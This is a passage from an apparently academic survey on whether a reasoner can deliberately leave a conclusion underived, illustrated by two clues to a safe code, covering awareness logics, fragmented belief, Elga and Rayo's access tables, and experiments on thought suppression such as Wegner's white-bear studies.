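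Practice changes which steps are short. The people who failed to avoid Pig Latin had learned the rule in the same experiment, and a good puzzle-solver might hear both clues and think "63" before deciding whether to work it out. If greater ability always made derivations automatic in this way, a near-omniscient reasoner could avoid drawing very few conclusions. But a reasoner can be good at deriving things on request without deriving them unasked. A chess program can find a forced checkmate in a position it is told to analyze, but it does nothing with positions it is never given. The evidence from people is mixed. Ricco and colleagues found that logic intruded more on the judgments of people more disposed to think analytically, but less on those of people with greater working memory.

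## Logics in which a reasoner lacks some consequences of its knowledge

Even if a person can decline an inference, it may not make sense to say she then knows both clues to the safe but not the code. In the possible-worlds model, this is a contradiction. Logicians have built other models in which it is consistent, mostly to represent people who overlook things, but these models can also represent someone who deliberately avoids drawing a conclusion.

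### A filter on knowledge

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, started from the idea that a person has to be aware of something before she can have beliefs about it. Their awareness logic keeps the possible worlds and adds a filter. At each world the agent has an awareness set, which is a set of sentences. Implicit knowledge works as in the possible-worlds model, and she knows a sentence explicitly if she knows it implicitly and it is in her awareness set. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, write K for implicit knowledge, A for awareness and X for explicit knowledge, so that

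Xφ holds exactly when Kφ and Aφ both hold.

"Awareness" here can mean almost any condition a reasoner must meet, beyond having information, to be able to use it. Halpern and Rêgo mention being familiar with the terms in a sentence, and being able to compute within a certain time whether the sentence is true. Awareness could equally mean having been willing to work out whether the sentence is true.

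Let p be "both clues are true" and q be "the code is 63". Suppose the agent considers only one world possible, and p and q are both true there. Then "if p then q" is also true there, so she implicitly knows all three sentences. The definitions allow her awareness set to contain p and "if p then q" but not q. In that case she explicitly knows the first two but not q, which is the position of Carroll's tortoise. Adding "the code is divisible by three" to her awareness set would give her explicit knowledge of that sentence, so she could answer a question about it and still not explicitly know q.

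The awareness filter is very permissive. Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that for any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness structure in which the agent explicitly knows exactly those sentences. The list can be absurd, as can an agent's knowledge in a model that admits every impossible world.

The filter also works on wording, so it can exclude one statement of a conclusion and let another through. An agent might lack "the code is 63" but have "the first digit is 6 and the second is 3". Or she might have "the code is above 62" and "the code is below 64", which determine the code only together. To keep her ignorant in any useful sense, the filter would have to exclude every paraphrase of the conclusion and at least one statement from every combination that implies it. Awareness logic allows a set with all these exclusions but includes no method for finding them.

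### Filtering by concept or topic

Many models use a less arbitrary filter. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, explains that economists are mostly interested in people who lack a concept, so they assume an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic statement in it. In Schipper's example, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows that a lawsuit might lower its value by $20 a share but has never thought of an innovation that might add $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Under the economists' assumption, the owner can't think that there will be no innovation, because that would require being aware of the innovation.

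Under this assumption, the small case with p and q becomes impossible. A reasoner who explicitly knows "if p then q" is aware of it and therefore of q. She also implicitly knows q, so she explicitly knows it. To avoid explicitly knowing q, she would have to lose awareness of every sentence that mentions it, including "the code is not 63" and the list of ten candidates that the first clue leaves. She would then do badly on some related questions, such as how many codes fit that clue.

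Schipper admits that the assumption is questionable, because people can sometimes think about each of several things without being able to connect them. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, allow for this while still basing awareness on concepts. They give the agent a belief base, the set of sentences she has accepted. She explicitly believes what is in the base and implicitly believes what follows from it. She is aware of any basic statement that appears somewhere in the base. If her base contains only p and "if p then q", she is aware of q and implicitly believes it, but she does not explicitly believe it because she has never added it. This seems to better describe the person with two clues, who can think about 63 but hasn't concluded that it is the code. The belief base also gives the filter a definite source, but it doesn't explain why the agent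 has added some consequences and not others.

Fagin and Halpern's original definition can wrongly count a conclusion as explicit knowledge when someone else mentions it. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, illustrate this with a geometry exam in which two students must say whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. The proof needs three facts, and one student is not aware of the fact about exterior angles, so she can't work out that two other angles add up to 60 degrees, the step before the answer. But she implicitly knows all three facts and everything that follows from them, including that the angle is 30 degrees, and she is aware of that statement because it is in the question. By the original definition she explicitly knows the answer, though she has no way of reaching it.

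Kubono and Tojo repair the definition by treating two worlds as indistinguishable to the student if they differ only in statements of which she is unaware. Suppose a second world differs from the actual one only in that the two angles do not add up to 60 degrees. The two worlds look the same to her. In the second world, however, her information no longer settles the answer, so she can't exclude a third world in which the angle is not 30 degrees. Under the new definition, she explicitly knows a statement only if she is aware of it and it is true in every world she can reach by a chain of steps like these two. She can reach the third world this way, so she does not explicitly know the answer.

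This helps a reasoner who wants to leave a conclusion underived, because a gap in the middle of the derivation can now remain even after a question mentions the conclusion. It would not help much with the safe, because anyone who hears "is it 63?" can check that 63 fits both clues. The repaired logic still bases awareness on concepts, so whoever explicitly knows p and "if p then q" explicitly knows q. Kubono and Tojo say they do not mean to cover the chess player who misses a checkmate because there are too many moves to search.

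Another proposal filters consequences by what they are about. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) divide a sentence's content into its topic and the set of worlds in which it is true. A person knows something if it is true in every world compatible with what she knows and its topic is part of the topic of what she knows. Negating a sentence adds nothing to its topic, and joining two sentences with "and" merges their topics. Someone who has never thought about prime numbers can therefore know that 113 guests came to a ball without knowing that the number of guests was prime. The same account explains William III's ignorance about nuclear war.

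Hawke and colleagues think that representing knowledge as a bare list of sentences leaves something out. If Smith knows that Jones is horrendously late, Smith must know that Jones is late. Inference can't account for the "must", since people can fail to make any given inference. They explain it by saying that Jones's being late is part of what Smith knows. "Jane is not both unfriendly and an admirer of Plutarch" follows from "Jane is friendly" but is not part of it. If it were, everyone who knew that Jane was friendly would know something about Plutarch, and by the same argument about everything else.

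Hawke and colleagues also divide a person's knowledge among separate frames of mind, because topics alone do not explain why she fails to put two known facts together. Fagin and Halpern's paper likewise included a logic with separate clusters of belief. Within one frame, though, a person who knows p and "if p then q" always knows q. Even when she combines two frames, she may not come to know what they jointly imply. Suppose Mary knows in one frame that her tax return has no mistakes, because she checked it carefully, and knows in another that her accountant, who is usually right, has reported a mistake. When she considers both, she may reasonably stop being sure of the return, and so lose that knowledge instead of learning that the accountant is wrong.

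The theory has an awkward consequence for mathematics. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is true and pure reasoning could establish it. It is then true in every possible world. Anyone who knows that the conjecture is either true or false has knowledge that covers its topic, so the logic implies that she knows the conjecture. Hawke and colleagues accept that this is implausible and that their system needs refinement. One option they consider is to admit mathematically impossible worlds.

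The theory has the same problem in the safe example. If a person has both clues in one frame of mind and can ask whether the code is 63, the theory says she already knows that it is. She can fail to know the code only if she cannot think about it or keeps the clues in separate frames of mind. Neither condition describes a person who understands the question and declines to answer it, so Lorini and Song's belief base is a better model of such a person.

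### Limiting how far deduction goes

In all these logics the filter is fixed in advance, and the number of steps to a conclusion makes no difference. In Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, each step is instead an action that uses up some of the agent's limited resources, which may include time, memory and attention. She can apply an inference rule only if it is one of her rules and she has enough resources left.

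Solaki's example uses two cards, each with a number on one side and a color on the other. Alice knows that any card with an even number is red on the other side. The first card shows an 8 and the second shows brown. She can infer by modus ponens that the first card is red on the other side, and by modus tollens that the second card's number is not even. At the start she also entertains impossible worlds, including one in which the second card is both brown and even. Applying modus tollens to that world would produce a contradiction, so the inference eliminates that world.

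Psychological experiments suggest that people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens, so Solaki assumes that it uses more of a reasoner's capacity. Suppose Alice has five units of capacity, modus ponens uses two and modus tollens uses four. If she starts with the first card, she has three units left, too few to reach the conclusion about the second. If she starts with the second card, she has one unit left and can't reach the conclusion about the first. Which conclusion she misses therefore depends on the order in which she considers the cards, as well as on how hard each inference is.

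Giving Alice more capacity closes both gaps, as with any limit on ability. But the model also lets an agent forget a rule, and Solaki's definition ties each rule to particular sentences. Formally, Alice could forget how to get from these two clues to this code and keep every other instance of the same rule. To miss the code, she would also have to forget a step on every other route to it, and nothing in the model explains how a mind could forget a single instance of a rule it otherwise uses freely.

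### Whether the choice of logic matters

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of representing a reasoner who is not omniscient. The simplest lists the sentences the agent knows. The second is awareness logic. The third gives the agent an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" for each sentence, and counts the agent as knowing those that get a "yes". The fourth adds impossible worlds. If the models allow an agent who considers no world possible, the four approaches are equally expressive, and each can represent an agent who knows any finite list of sentences. The only principles that hold in all such models are those of ordinary propositional logic, so knowing one thing never requires knowing another. All four approaches can therefore represent the small case with p and q, but they can also represent almost any other pattern of knowledge and ignorance.

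The equivalence fails if the agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world. In awareness logic, what she knows must then be consistent. She can know p and "if p then q" without knowing q, but she can't also know "not q". Impossible-worlds models impose the same requirement and also restrict beliefs about one's own beliefs. In these models, an agent can't believe that she believes the code is 63 without believing that it is 63. Awareness logic allows this because its filter may let through "she believes the code is 63" but not "the code is 63".

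The two approaches differ more when Halpern and Pucella add probabilities. Awareness logic keeps the ordinary laws of probability, so two sentences true in the same worlds always have the same probability. An agent with both clues considers only worlds in which the code is 63, so that code has a probability of 1 whatever her awareness set contains. The awareness set can stop her from explicitly knowing the code, but it can't give her a credence of 0.1 in it. Impossible worlds allow that credence, because she can divide her credence among worlds in which both clues hold and the code is 63, 36, 45 and so on. But then the only remaining law is that each probability lies between 0 and 1, and her credences in a sentence and its negation may add up to more than 1. Someone who has decided not to work out the code but may have to bet on it needs an approach between these two.

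Halpern and Pucella sketch a way to generate suitable impossible worlds. Alice cares whether each of several numbers is prime, so she starts with a world for every combination of answers. She knows that only one of them is possible but not which. A test then removes the worlds it can show to be impossible, and a more powerful test removes more. A powerful enough test leaves only the correct combination, so a near-omniscient reasoner that still has several worlds left has probably not run the test.

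They recommend choosing a model according to why the agent lacks the knowledge. She may not have thought of something, may be unable to compute it, or may have a mistaken picture of the situation. None of these involves deciding not to derive something. The algorithmic model could easily represent such a decision with an algorithm that returns "?" whenever someone asks for the code. But if the algorithm computes the answer before returning "?", the agent is only refusing to tell.

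### Knowing one's own gaps

If awareness depends on concepts, a person can never explicitly know that she is unaware of a particular statement q. To know this, she would have to be aware of the statement "I am unaware of q", and therefore of q. Kubono and Tojo prove that such knowledge is impossible in their logic.

An agent can still know that she is unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo mention a family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist because the oncologist will think of things that the doctor would not, though the doctor can't name any of them. To represent this, they extend awareness logic so that an agent can know "there is a statement of which I am unaware" without knowing of any particular statement that she is unaware of it. In their worked example, an investor knows that a broker is aware of something she has not thought of, namely that Amazon is about to announce a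 large rise in earnings.

If the awareness set can be any list of sentences, the agent can know about a particular gap. In Halpern and Pucella's treatment of a prime number n, Alice's awareness set may include "I do not know that n is prime" but not "n is prime", and then she knows that she can't compute the answer. This suits deliberate abstention better, because a person who has not worked out the code can easily think about 63. There is still a limit to what she can know about her gap without learning the code. She can know "I do not know that the code is 63", since she could say the same of all the other codes. But if she knew "That the code is 63 is one of the consequences I have left underived", she would know the code, because a consequence of true clues is true. Like the doctor, she can know that she lacks a conclusion, but she can't identify it without having it.

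Schipper sets out a theorem, proved by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini in 1998, which shows that this kind of gap can't be modelled using facts alone, that is, with people knowing or being unaware of sets of worlds instead of sentences. Suppose a person is unaware of some fact E. The theorem assumes that she is then also unaware of being unaware of E, and that when a person is unaware of something, she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. So she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. The theorem also assumes that nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a specific fact, which makes "she does not know that she is unaware of E" true in every world. If she knows whatever is true in every world, she does know this, which is a contradiction. In such a model, nobody can be unaware of anything.

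In awareness logic, an agent can lack some consequences of its knowledge because it can be aware of one sentence but not of another that is true in exactly the same worlds. A blind spot therefore has to depend on how the reasoner represents a conclusion, and if it covers only some representations, the reasoner may still reach the conclusion through another.

The remaining difficulty is who or what maintains the filter. Halpern and Pucella say that anyone who uses an awareness structure must explain where its awareness sets come from, and that the structure describes the situation as the modeler sees it. Schipper points out that if the buyer of the firm saw the diagram of her own awareness, she would presumably learn of the lawsuit. Similarly, a person who kept a list of sentences to exclude would find "the code is 63" on it. She could exclude all hundred sentences of the form "the code is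 …" instead, so that the list would not reveal the code. But she would then also have to exclude many statements about the separate digits, and with them the answers to some questions she is permitted to ask.

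## Beliefs held in separate fragments

A person could also fail to work out the code, without any filter on her conclusions, if she never thought of the two clues together. She would think of the sum clue (the digits add up to nine) in some situations and the doubling clue (the first digit is twice the second) in others. Several philosophers and logicians hold that ordinary minds are divided in roughly this way, into bodies of belief, or fragments, that are each internally coherent and available only under some conditions.

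### Two maps of Princeton

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, yet Lewis did not believe everything. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that different situations brought different fragments into use. One fragment contained his belief about the street's direction and another his belief about the railroad's, while both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, compares such a mind to an atlas in which each page is a consistent map and the person uses one page at a time.

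For Lewis, a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment. He was inclined to think that each fragment contains everything it entails. If so, a person who believes a premise also believes whatever follows from it alone, because the fragment that contains the premise also contains the conclusion. But they may not believe what follows from two premises together, even the simple conjunction "A and B", because there may be no fragment that contains both. A person can therefore believe the sum clue and the doubling clue without believing their conjunction or the code.

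When Lewis put his beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest. The clues to the safe are consistent, so no contradiction would prompt someone who knows them to compare them.

Robert Stalnaker needed fragments for a different reason, which Bjerring and Tang explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (2023). He identified the content of a belief with a set of possible worlds, which leads to logical omniscience. He explained apparent ignorance of a theorem as ignorance of what a sentence means. But if someone knows that a logic's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth, this information implies that every theorem is true. Stalnaker replied that the information may be spread over several belief states, which guide the person in different kinds of situation. More than one state can guide a person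 at the same time, as in a case Egan adapts from Stalnaker, where a man plays expert chess while sincerely giving his friends terrible advice about their games.

### Frames of mind

Fagin and Halpern turned this idea into a logic of local reasoning in the paper that introduced awareness logic. The agent has several sets of possible worlds, one for each frame of mind, and believes a statement if at least one of these sets contains only worlds where it is true (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, 1995). She implicitly believes a statement if it is true in every world that all the sets share (definition as restated in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, 2018).

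In the example of the safe, one frame contains the ten codes that fit the sum clue, and the other contains the five that fit the doubling clue (00, 21, 42, 63 and 84). "The code is 63" is not true of every code in either frame, so she does not explicitly believe it. But 63 is the only code in both frames, so she believes it implicitly. She reasons perfectly within each frame. She knows from the sum clue that the code is divisible by nine, and from the doubling clue that it is divisible by seven, because every code that fits the doubling clue is 21 times its second digit.

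The awareness filter could exclude a sentence but let a paraphrase of it through. Local reasoning avoids this weakness because its definition of explicit belief does not depend on how a sentence is worded. If neither frame contains the code, neither contains a paraphrase of it.

Fagin and colleagues also describe "narrow-minded" agents, who believe in each frame of mind that it is the only one they have. A narrow-minded person with the sum clue in mind would sincerely say that she knew nothing else about the code. She would not want to keep the clues apart, because she would not know there was another clue.

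### Access tables

Local reasoning does not specify when a person is in which frame of mind. Elga and Rayo add this with what they call an access table. They imagine two people trying to think of a six-letter English word that ends in MT. One comes up with "dreamt". The other gives up, although he can spell "dreamt" in an essay and would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. Each row of his table pairs a condition with a coherent set of credences. His credence that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T is high in the row for working on the puzzle with the word in mind and low in the row for working on it without the word in mind.

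Under Elga and Rayo's choice rule, a person should do whatever has the highest expected utility according to the row for her present condition. So it can be rational for the second solver to leave the puzzle blank. They don't conclude that he doubts how to spell "dreamt", because they ascribe beliefs based on the whole table.

They apply the same rule to thinking. Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence about the weather is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at once. He can accept, refuse or think it over. Each time he attends to a new part of the sentence, he learns a little about how its parts fit together, and every row of his table is updated with this information. Eventually every row gives the sentence a credence of zero, and he refuses the bet. At each stage, he should attend to whatever has the highest expected utility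 by his current credences. He should therefore choose a new part of the sentence, which might save him £5, over a childhood memory, which would not.

Deciding what to think about can itself take thought, which could start a regress. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this problem and leave it partly open. They regard the table and the rule as a theorist's description of Watson from outside, so he does not have to consider a sentence to decide whether to consider it.

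### A table for the two clues

Suppose the owner of the clues has them in separate rows, and within each row she considers all the remaining codes equally likely.

| What she is thinking about | Information available | Credence that the code is above fifty | Credence that the code is 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the digits | They add up to nine | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The ratio of the digits | The first is twice the second | 0.4 | 0.2 |

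She needs only the sum clue to tell whether the code is divisible by nine, but she needs both clues to tell whether it is above fifty. With only the sum clue in mind, she would call it an even chance, and with only the doubling clue, she would bet slightly against it, even though her information settles the matter. If the question brings both clues to mind, she enters a new condition with its own row, and the only code compatible with the information in that row is 63. Elga and Rayo's theory allows that she might not yet recognize the sentence "the code is 63" as true, but a few more moments of attention would be enough.

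She could do better if the row with the sum clue also included just one part of the doubling clue, that the first digit is not smaller than the second. That would leave five codes, all above fifty, so she could correctly say that the code is above fifty while her credence in 63 rose only to 0.2. In this case, fragmentation lets her answer a related question without reaching the forbidden conclusion that the code is 63.

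But such answers can be combined to reveal the code. She can use the sum clue alone to say that the code is divisible by nine, and the doubling clue alone to say that it is divisible by seven. Only 00 and 63 are divisible by both, so if she also remembers that the code is above fifty, she can deduce that it is 63. To avoid this, she would have to keep her own answers apart as well as the clues. Even then, a questioner could write her answers down and combine them.

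### What fragments explain

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that fragments explain anything. If a person has conflicting beliefs about which way some streets run, we can predict the directions he will give only if we know which fragment will be active. But calling a fragment active just means that its beliefs guide what he does, so the theory amounts to saying that when he is disposed to act as if something is true, he is disposed to act as if it is true.

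Psychologists have found that whether someone retrieves a memory depends partly on how recently and how often they have used it, and on cues. For example, someone may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until she sees the letters "Sal". But these factors differ from one memory to the next, even within a single memory system, so they don't sort beliefs into fragments. Norby argues that once we know the conditions for retrieving each belief, positing fragments explains nothing more.

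Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, agree that a table with too many narrow conditions would merely list dispositions. They recommend conditions fine enough to capture a person's rational behavior but coarse enough to reveal a pattern. For example, Jack can give his neighbor's apartment number when he hears her name, but can't give her name when he hears the number. They do not claim that the rows correspond to parts of the mind. This is a reasonable defense of tables as a way to predict behavior. It is less useful for keeping two clues apart, because a table describes the separation but not what maintains it.

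Norby also argues that the theory can't distinguish believing something from going along with it. If a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may talk as if the tooth were gold while knowing that it isn't. A person who discusses the sum of the digits as if she had never heard the doubling clue may lack access to it, or she may know the code and be pretending, and her behavior in that conversation would be the same in either case.

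Bjerring and Tang object that if a fragment contains some premises and the rules of inference, it also contains everything that can be derived from them in small, obvious steps, however long the derivation. A first-year logic student with two premises and a few rules in mind would know enormously complex theorems. A defender could say that the premises and rules for even a simple inference are usually in different fragments, but then nothing guarantees that the student can make that inference. Elga and Rayo might reply that the student is not yet attending to the conclusion. Bjerring and Tang ask why not, when the conclusion can be as simple as "B and (A and B)" and she is already attending to A, B and the rule for joining them.

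Schwarz (2004) pointed out that the rules of chess and the position together imply which move is better, so a fragmentation theorist has to say that a player who misses it failed to combine the two. Soysal, quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, considers this ad hoc because people don't stop knowing the rules or the position while they play. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes limits on processing instead. A machine with a fixed time to transform one formula into another will detect short entailments and miss long ones, even if its beliefs are undivided.

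Bjerring and Tang object convincingly that the fragment account makes ordinary people out to be better at logic than they are. The objection has less force for a near-omniscient reasoner, which would draw most of the conclusions available within a fragment. To miss the code, such a reasoner must hold the two clues in separate fragments, since it would soon work out the code from any fragment that contained both.

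In his 2026 post on logical omniscience, Schwarz objects that fragmentation is too crude to explain why a chess player can combine two or three facts but not eight. He thinks the general difficulty is retrieving information in the format a task requires from a memory that stores it in many formats and may index it badly. An example from Elga and Rayo illustrates this. In the early 1980s, hackers prized "reverse" phone books, sorted by number instead of name. An ordinary phone book contained the same listings, but finding the name for a number could mean reading hundreds of pages.

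If this is right, ordinary failures to combine information are little help to someone trying to avoid deriving the code, because she has only two facts to combine and both are about digits. Greater ability would also close many of the gaps Schwarz describes. For example, a reasoner that could read the whole phone book in an instant would not need a reverse phone book.

### Keeping the clues apart on purpose

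Beliefs can stay separate even when combining them would be easy. Stalnaker imagined a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component computes whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, their results are enough to determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't do this because nothing connects the components. Making either component faster would not help. If an engineer adds a third component that receives the two results, the machine can answer the question about the sum, even though no component has both numbers. The same kind of limited exchange let the owner of the clues say that the code is above fifty.

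An engineer can design such a machine from outside, but a person who divides her own beliefs has to do it from within. If she has heard both clues and is deciding to keep them apart, she has both in mind while she decides, so one fragment contains both. If fragments contain everything they entail, that fragment also contains the code, and by Lewis's definition she believes that the code is 63. A real person might stop before working it out, but a near-omniscient reasoner probably would not. The same problem arises if some part of her mind has permanent access to both clues in order to decide what may pass between them. An organization can give that job to someone who is allowed to know the code, but a single mind with such a part would contain the conclusion it was trying to avoid.

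She can avoid this by resolving, before she hears the second clue, never to think about the two together. To do so, she needs to know only that both clues concern the same safe. No part of her has to see both clues, but the rule also prevents her from working out whether the code is above fifty. A more permissive rule is hard to write without knowing what the clues say. For example, telling her that the first digit is not smaller than the second was safe because the digits add up to nine. If they had added up to 17, the code could only have been 89 or 98, and the same clue would have revealed it.

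The fragments must also stay separate. Egan points out that they would grow more alike if each took in all new evidence, so some of them must miss some of it. In ordinary life, the separation rarely lasts once the missing information matters. Egan describes a friend who, after a power cut turned off the television, went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same electricity. The friend saw the mistake at once when the computer didn't turn on. A question that mentions both the sum and the ratio of the digits would probably bring the two clues together in the same way.

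Egan also argues that being fragmented can be rational. A person with an unreliable way of forming beliefs may do well to keep those beliefs separate from her others. For example, someone convinced by a philosophy class that there is no causation might let that belief guide her in the seminar room but not at the billiard table. This argument does not justify separating the clues, which are reliable and do not undermine each other. The person with the clues would need a reason to avoid the conclusion itself, such as her promise.

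Elga and Rayo conclude that rationality often requires ordinary people to think in ways that make their minds more unified. One reason is that, in their model, each new piece of logical information is added to every row and nobody forgets anything. They call the model a toy and expect that in a more general version the new information would not be added to some rows. Another reason is that thinking often improves a decision. Someone who could win money by opening the safe has a reason to combine the clues. But if she counts learning the code as a serious loss, the same rule can require her to think about something else.

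Rational attention therefore does not always unify the fragments, but it can easily do so here, because every permitted question that depends on both clues gives her a new reason to combine them. The rule also applies to each row separately, and Elga and Rayo allow a person's values, as well as her credences, to differ between rows. If she remembers her promise while thinking about the sum but not while thinking about the ratio, she has no reason to stop when she is thinking about the ratio. So at least the promise has to be in every fragment from which she could reach the other clue.

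## Suppressing a thought and watching for it

Someone who has promised not to combine the two clues has to remember her promise whenever either clue comes up. She may also need a guard, a process that watches for a forbidden line of thought and stops it. A familiar worry is that a guard has to contain the thought it watches for. Dostoevsky's example was a polar bear, which keeps coming to mind when a person tries not to think of it. If conclusions work the same way, trying to avoid one would make a person think of it.

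### Why avoiding a thought seems to require having it

The argument has three premises:

1. To avoid a thought reliably, a person needs some process that detects the thought, or its approach, and stops it.
2. A process can detect a thought only if it has a representation of that thought to compare with what is going on in the mind.
3. If a person's mind contains a representation of a thought, she is thinking it, or is at least more likely to.

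Together they imply that the effort to avoid a thought reliably tends to bring it to mind.

The first premise holds only if something might prompt the thought. A woman who hears both clues, moves abroad and never thinks of the safe again has avoided working out the code without guarding against it. But she has been lucky, because one question about the digits could still lead her to work it out. Someone who has to answer related questions probably needs to guard against the thought.

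The second premise is plausible, but it leaves open how much the representation has to include. A librarian can keep readers away from a sealed envelope without knowing what is in it. Similarly, a guard could watch for "whatever the two clues imply together", which picks out the code without revealing it. Only a guard watching for the number 63 itself would need the code, which somebody would first have to derive.

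The third premise is the weakest, because it treats every representation of a thought as an instance of the thought. It also ignores the difference between having a thought and believing it. A person trying not to think of white bears fails as soon as she thinks of one. But the owner of the clues can safely think of 63 as one of ten candidates, and she fails only if she concludes that it is the code. These objections don't rule out the more modest claim that watching for a thought makes it more likely to occur, which psychologists have been testing since the 1980s.

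### The white-bear experiments

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues based an experiment on Dostoevsky's bear. Participants spent one period trying not to think of a white bear and another trying to think of one, and they signaled each time it came to mind. One group suppressed the thought first, and the other suppressed it second. When trying to think of the bear, participants who had already suppressed the thought had it more often than those who had not yet done so. Psychologists call this the rebound effect.

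Wegner's group suggested that the distractions people used caused the rebound. Someone who looks at a computer to avoid thinking about the bear comes to associate the computer with avoiding that thought, so seeing the computer later reminds her of the bear. However, the two groups deliberately thought about the bear at different points in the session, so fatigue could also explain the difference between them.

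In 1994 Wegner proposed a more general theory, in which two processes work together to control a thought. One is a deliberate, effortful search for something else to think about, as when a dieter tries to think about her holiday plans instead of food. The other is an automatic monitor that keeps checking for signs of the unwanted thought with little effort. Normally the search fills the mind and the monitor finds little. If stress or another task uses up the person's attention, the search falters but the monitor continues, and its sensitivity to the unwanted thought helps bring that thought to mind. Wegner called such failures ironic effects. He accepted a version of the third premise, but predicted that suppression would backfire only in some conditions.

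Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) tested this in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* by combining 31 studies published between 1987 and 2015. They separated studies that imposed a mental load during suppression, such as memorizing a string of numbers, from studies that did not. The effect size d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Here it is positive if people who suppressed a thought had it more than people who had concentrated on it.

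| When researchers measured the thought | Number of effects | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, under load | 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | 41 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

The result without load exaggerates how well suppression works, because the control groups were trying to think of the target. It shows only that people who avoid a thought have it less than people who try to have it. Wang and colleagues excluded experiments in which the control group could think about anything. They reasoned that suppressing and concentrating are both efforts that can fail, and that an ironic effect requires such a failure.

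The same comparison makes the result under load more surprising, because people avoiding a thought had it more in mind than people trying to have it. But the estimate comes from only seven effects and 355 people. Load also seems to make concentrating harder, so part of the difference may arise because the control groups thought of the target less. Most of the studies that found the effect used indirect measures, such as reaction times, while the only one that found no effect asked people to report their thoughts. Wang and colleagues suspect that people underreport thoughts they have agreed to avoid. But an indirect measure may detect that a word is easily available to someone who is not consciously thinking of it.

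The evidence for a rebound is weaker still. An earlier analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), found a small to moderate rebound. Small studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect, and when Wang and colleagues corrected for this, their estimate fell from 0.19 to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. They caution that the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. But *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) adds that in 46% of the effects in their analysis, the thought occurred less after suppression. Niczyporuk concludes that nobody has convincingly demonstrated the paradoxical effects of suppression in healthy people.

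Even where suppression does backfire, a monitor may not be the cause. People often want to do what someone has just forbidden, a tendency that psychologists call reactance. *Taming the white bear* reports that people suppressed a thought better when they had permission to think it, even under cognitive load. Another theory holds that people who notice the thought returning despite their efforts infer that they must want to think it. Neither explanation would apply to every reasoner. A reasoner that chose its own restriction, and still accepted its reasons for doing so, might feel little urge to rebel.

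If Wegner's theory is right, greater capacity should help, because suppression backfires when people are too busy to find something else to think about, and a near-omniscient reasoner would seldom be that busy. With automatic inference, by contrast, practice can make an unwanted conclusion come sooner. But these experiments measure how often or how readily a thought comes to mind. Someone who thinks of a bear twice instead of ten times counts as a success, whereas the owner of the clues fails if they work out the code even once. The experiments also last only a few minutes, and Wang and colleagues found no study of cognitive load in which people suppressed a thought for more than ten minutes.

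### Stopping a memory

In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced a different method, the Think/No-Think task, which has produced more favorable results for suppression. Participants first learn pairs of words, such as "waffle" and "maple". They then see the first word of some pairs and must either recall its partner or keep the partner from coming to mind. The other pairs do not appear in this phase and serve as a baseline. Finally, the experimenters unexpectedly ask for all the partners. Anderson and Green found that people remembered suppressed words less well than baseline words, an effect known as suppression-induced forgetting.

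The final test often has two parts. In one, people see "waffle" again and try to remember "maple". Poor recall might mean only that the link between the two words has weakened. In the other, they see a new cue, such as "tree" and the letter M. If they still have trouble, suppression has probably affected the memory of "maple" itself. Brain-imaging studies, as Niczyporuk describes them, suggest that this may happen because the prefrontal cortex sends a signal that reduces activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in retrieving memories.

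In this task, unlike in the white-bear experiments, the experimenter doesn't name the thought to avoid. The participant knows it only as whatever goes with "waffle". Anderson and a colleague argue that naming the thought makes suppression needlessly hard, because people must avoid an item while remembering that it is the item to avoid. Niczyporuk agrees that leaving it unnamed might help, but notes that people in white-bear studies often succeed even though they know exactly what to avoid. This bears on the argument from representation because, whether or not the thought is named, a person can have a usable description of it without having it constantly in mind.

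Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, used a version of the task with fears about the future. They recruited 120 adults from 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and trained them by video call over three days. Each person supplied a list of events and a reminder word for each. Sixty-one practiced suppressing thoughts of feared events, and the other 59 practiced with neutral ones. On each attempt, participants saw the reminder for four seconds, recognized the event it stood for, and tried to keep out any further thoughts or images of it. They did this 36 times per event.

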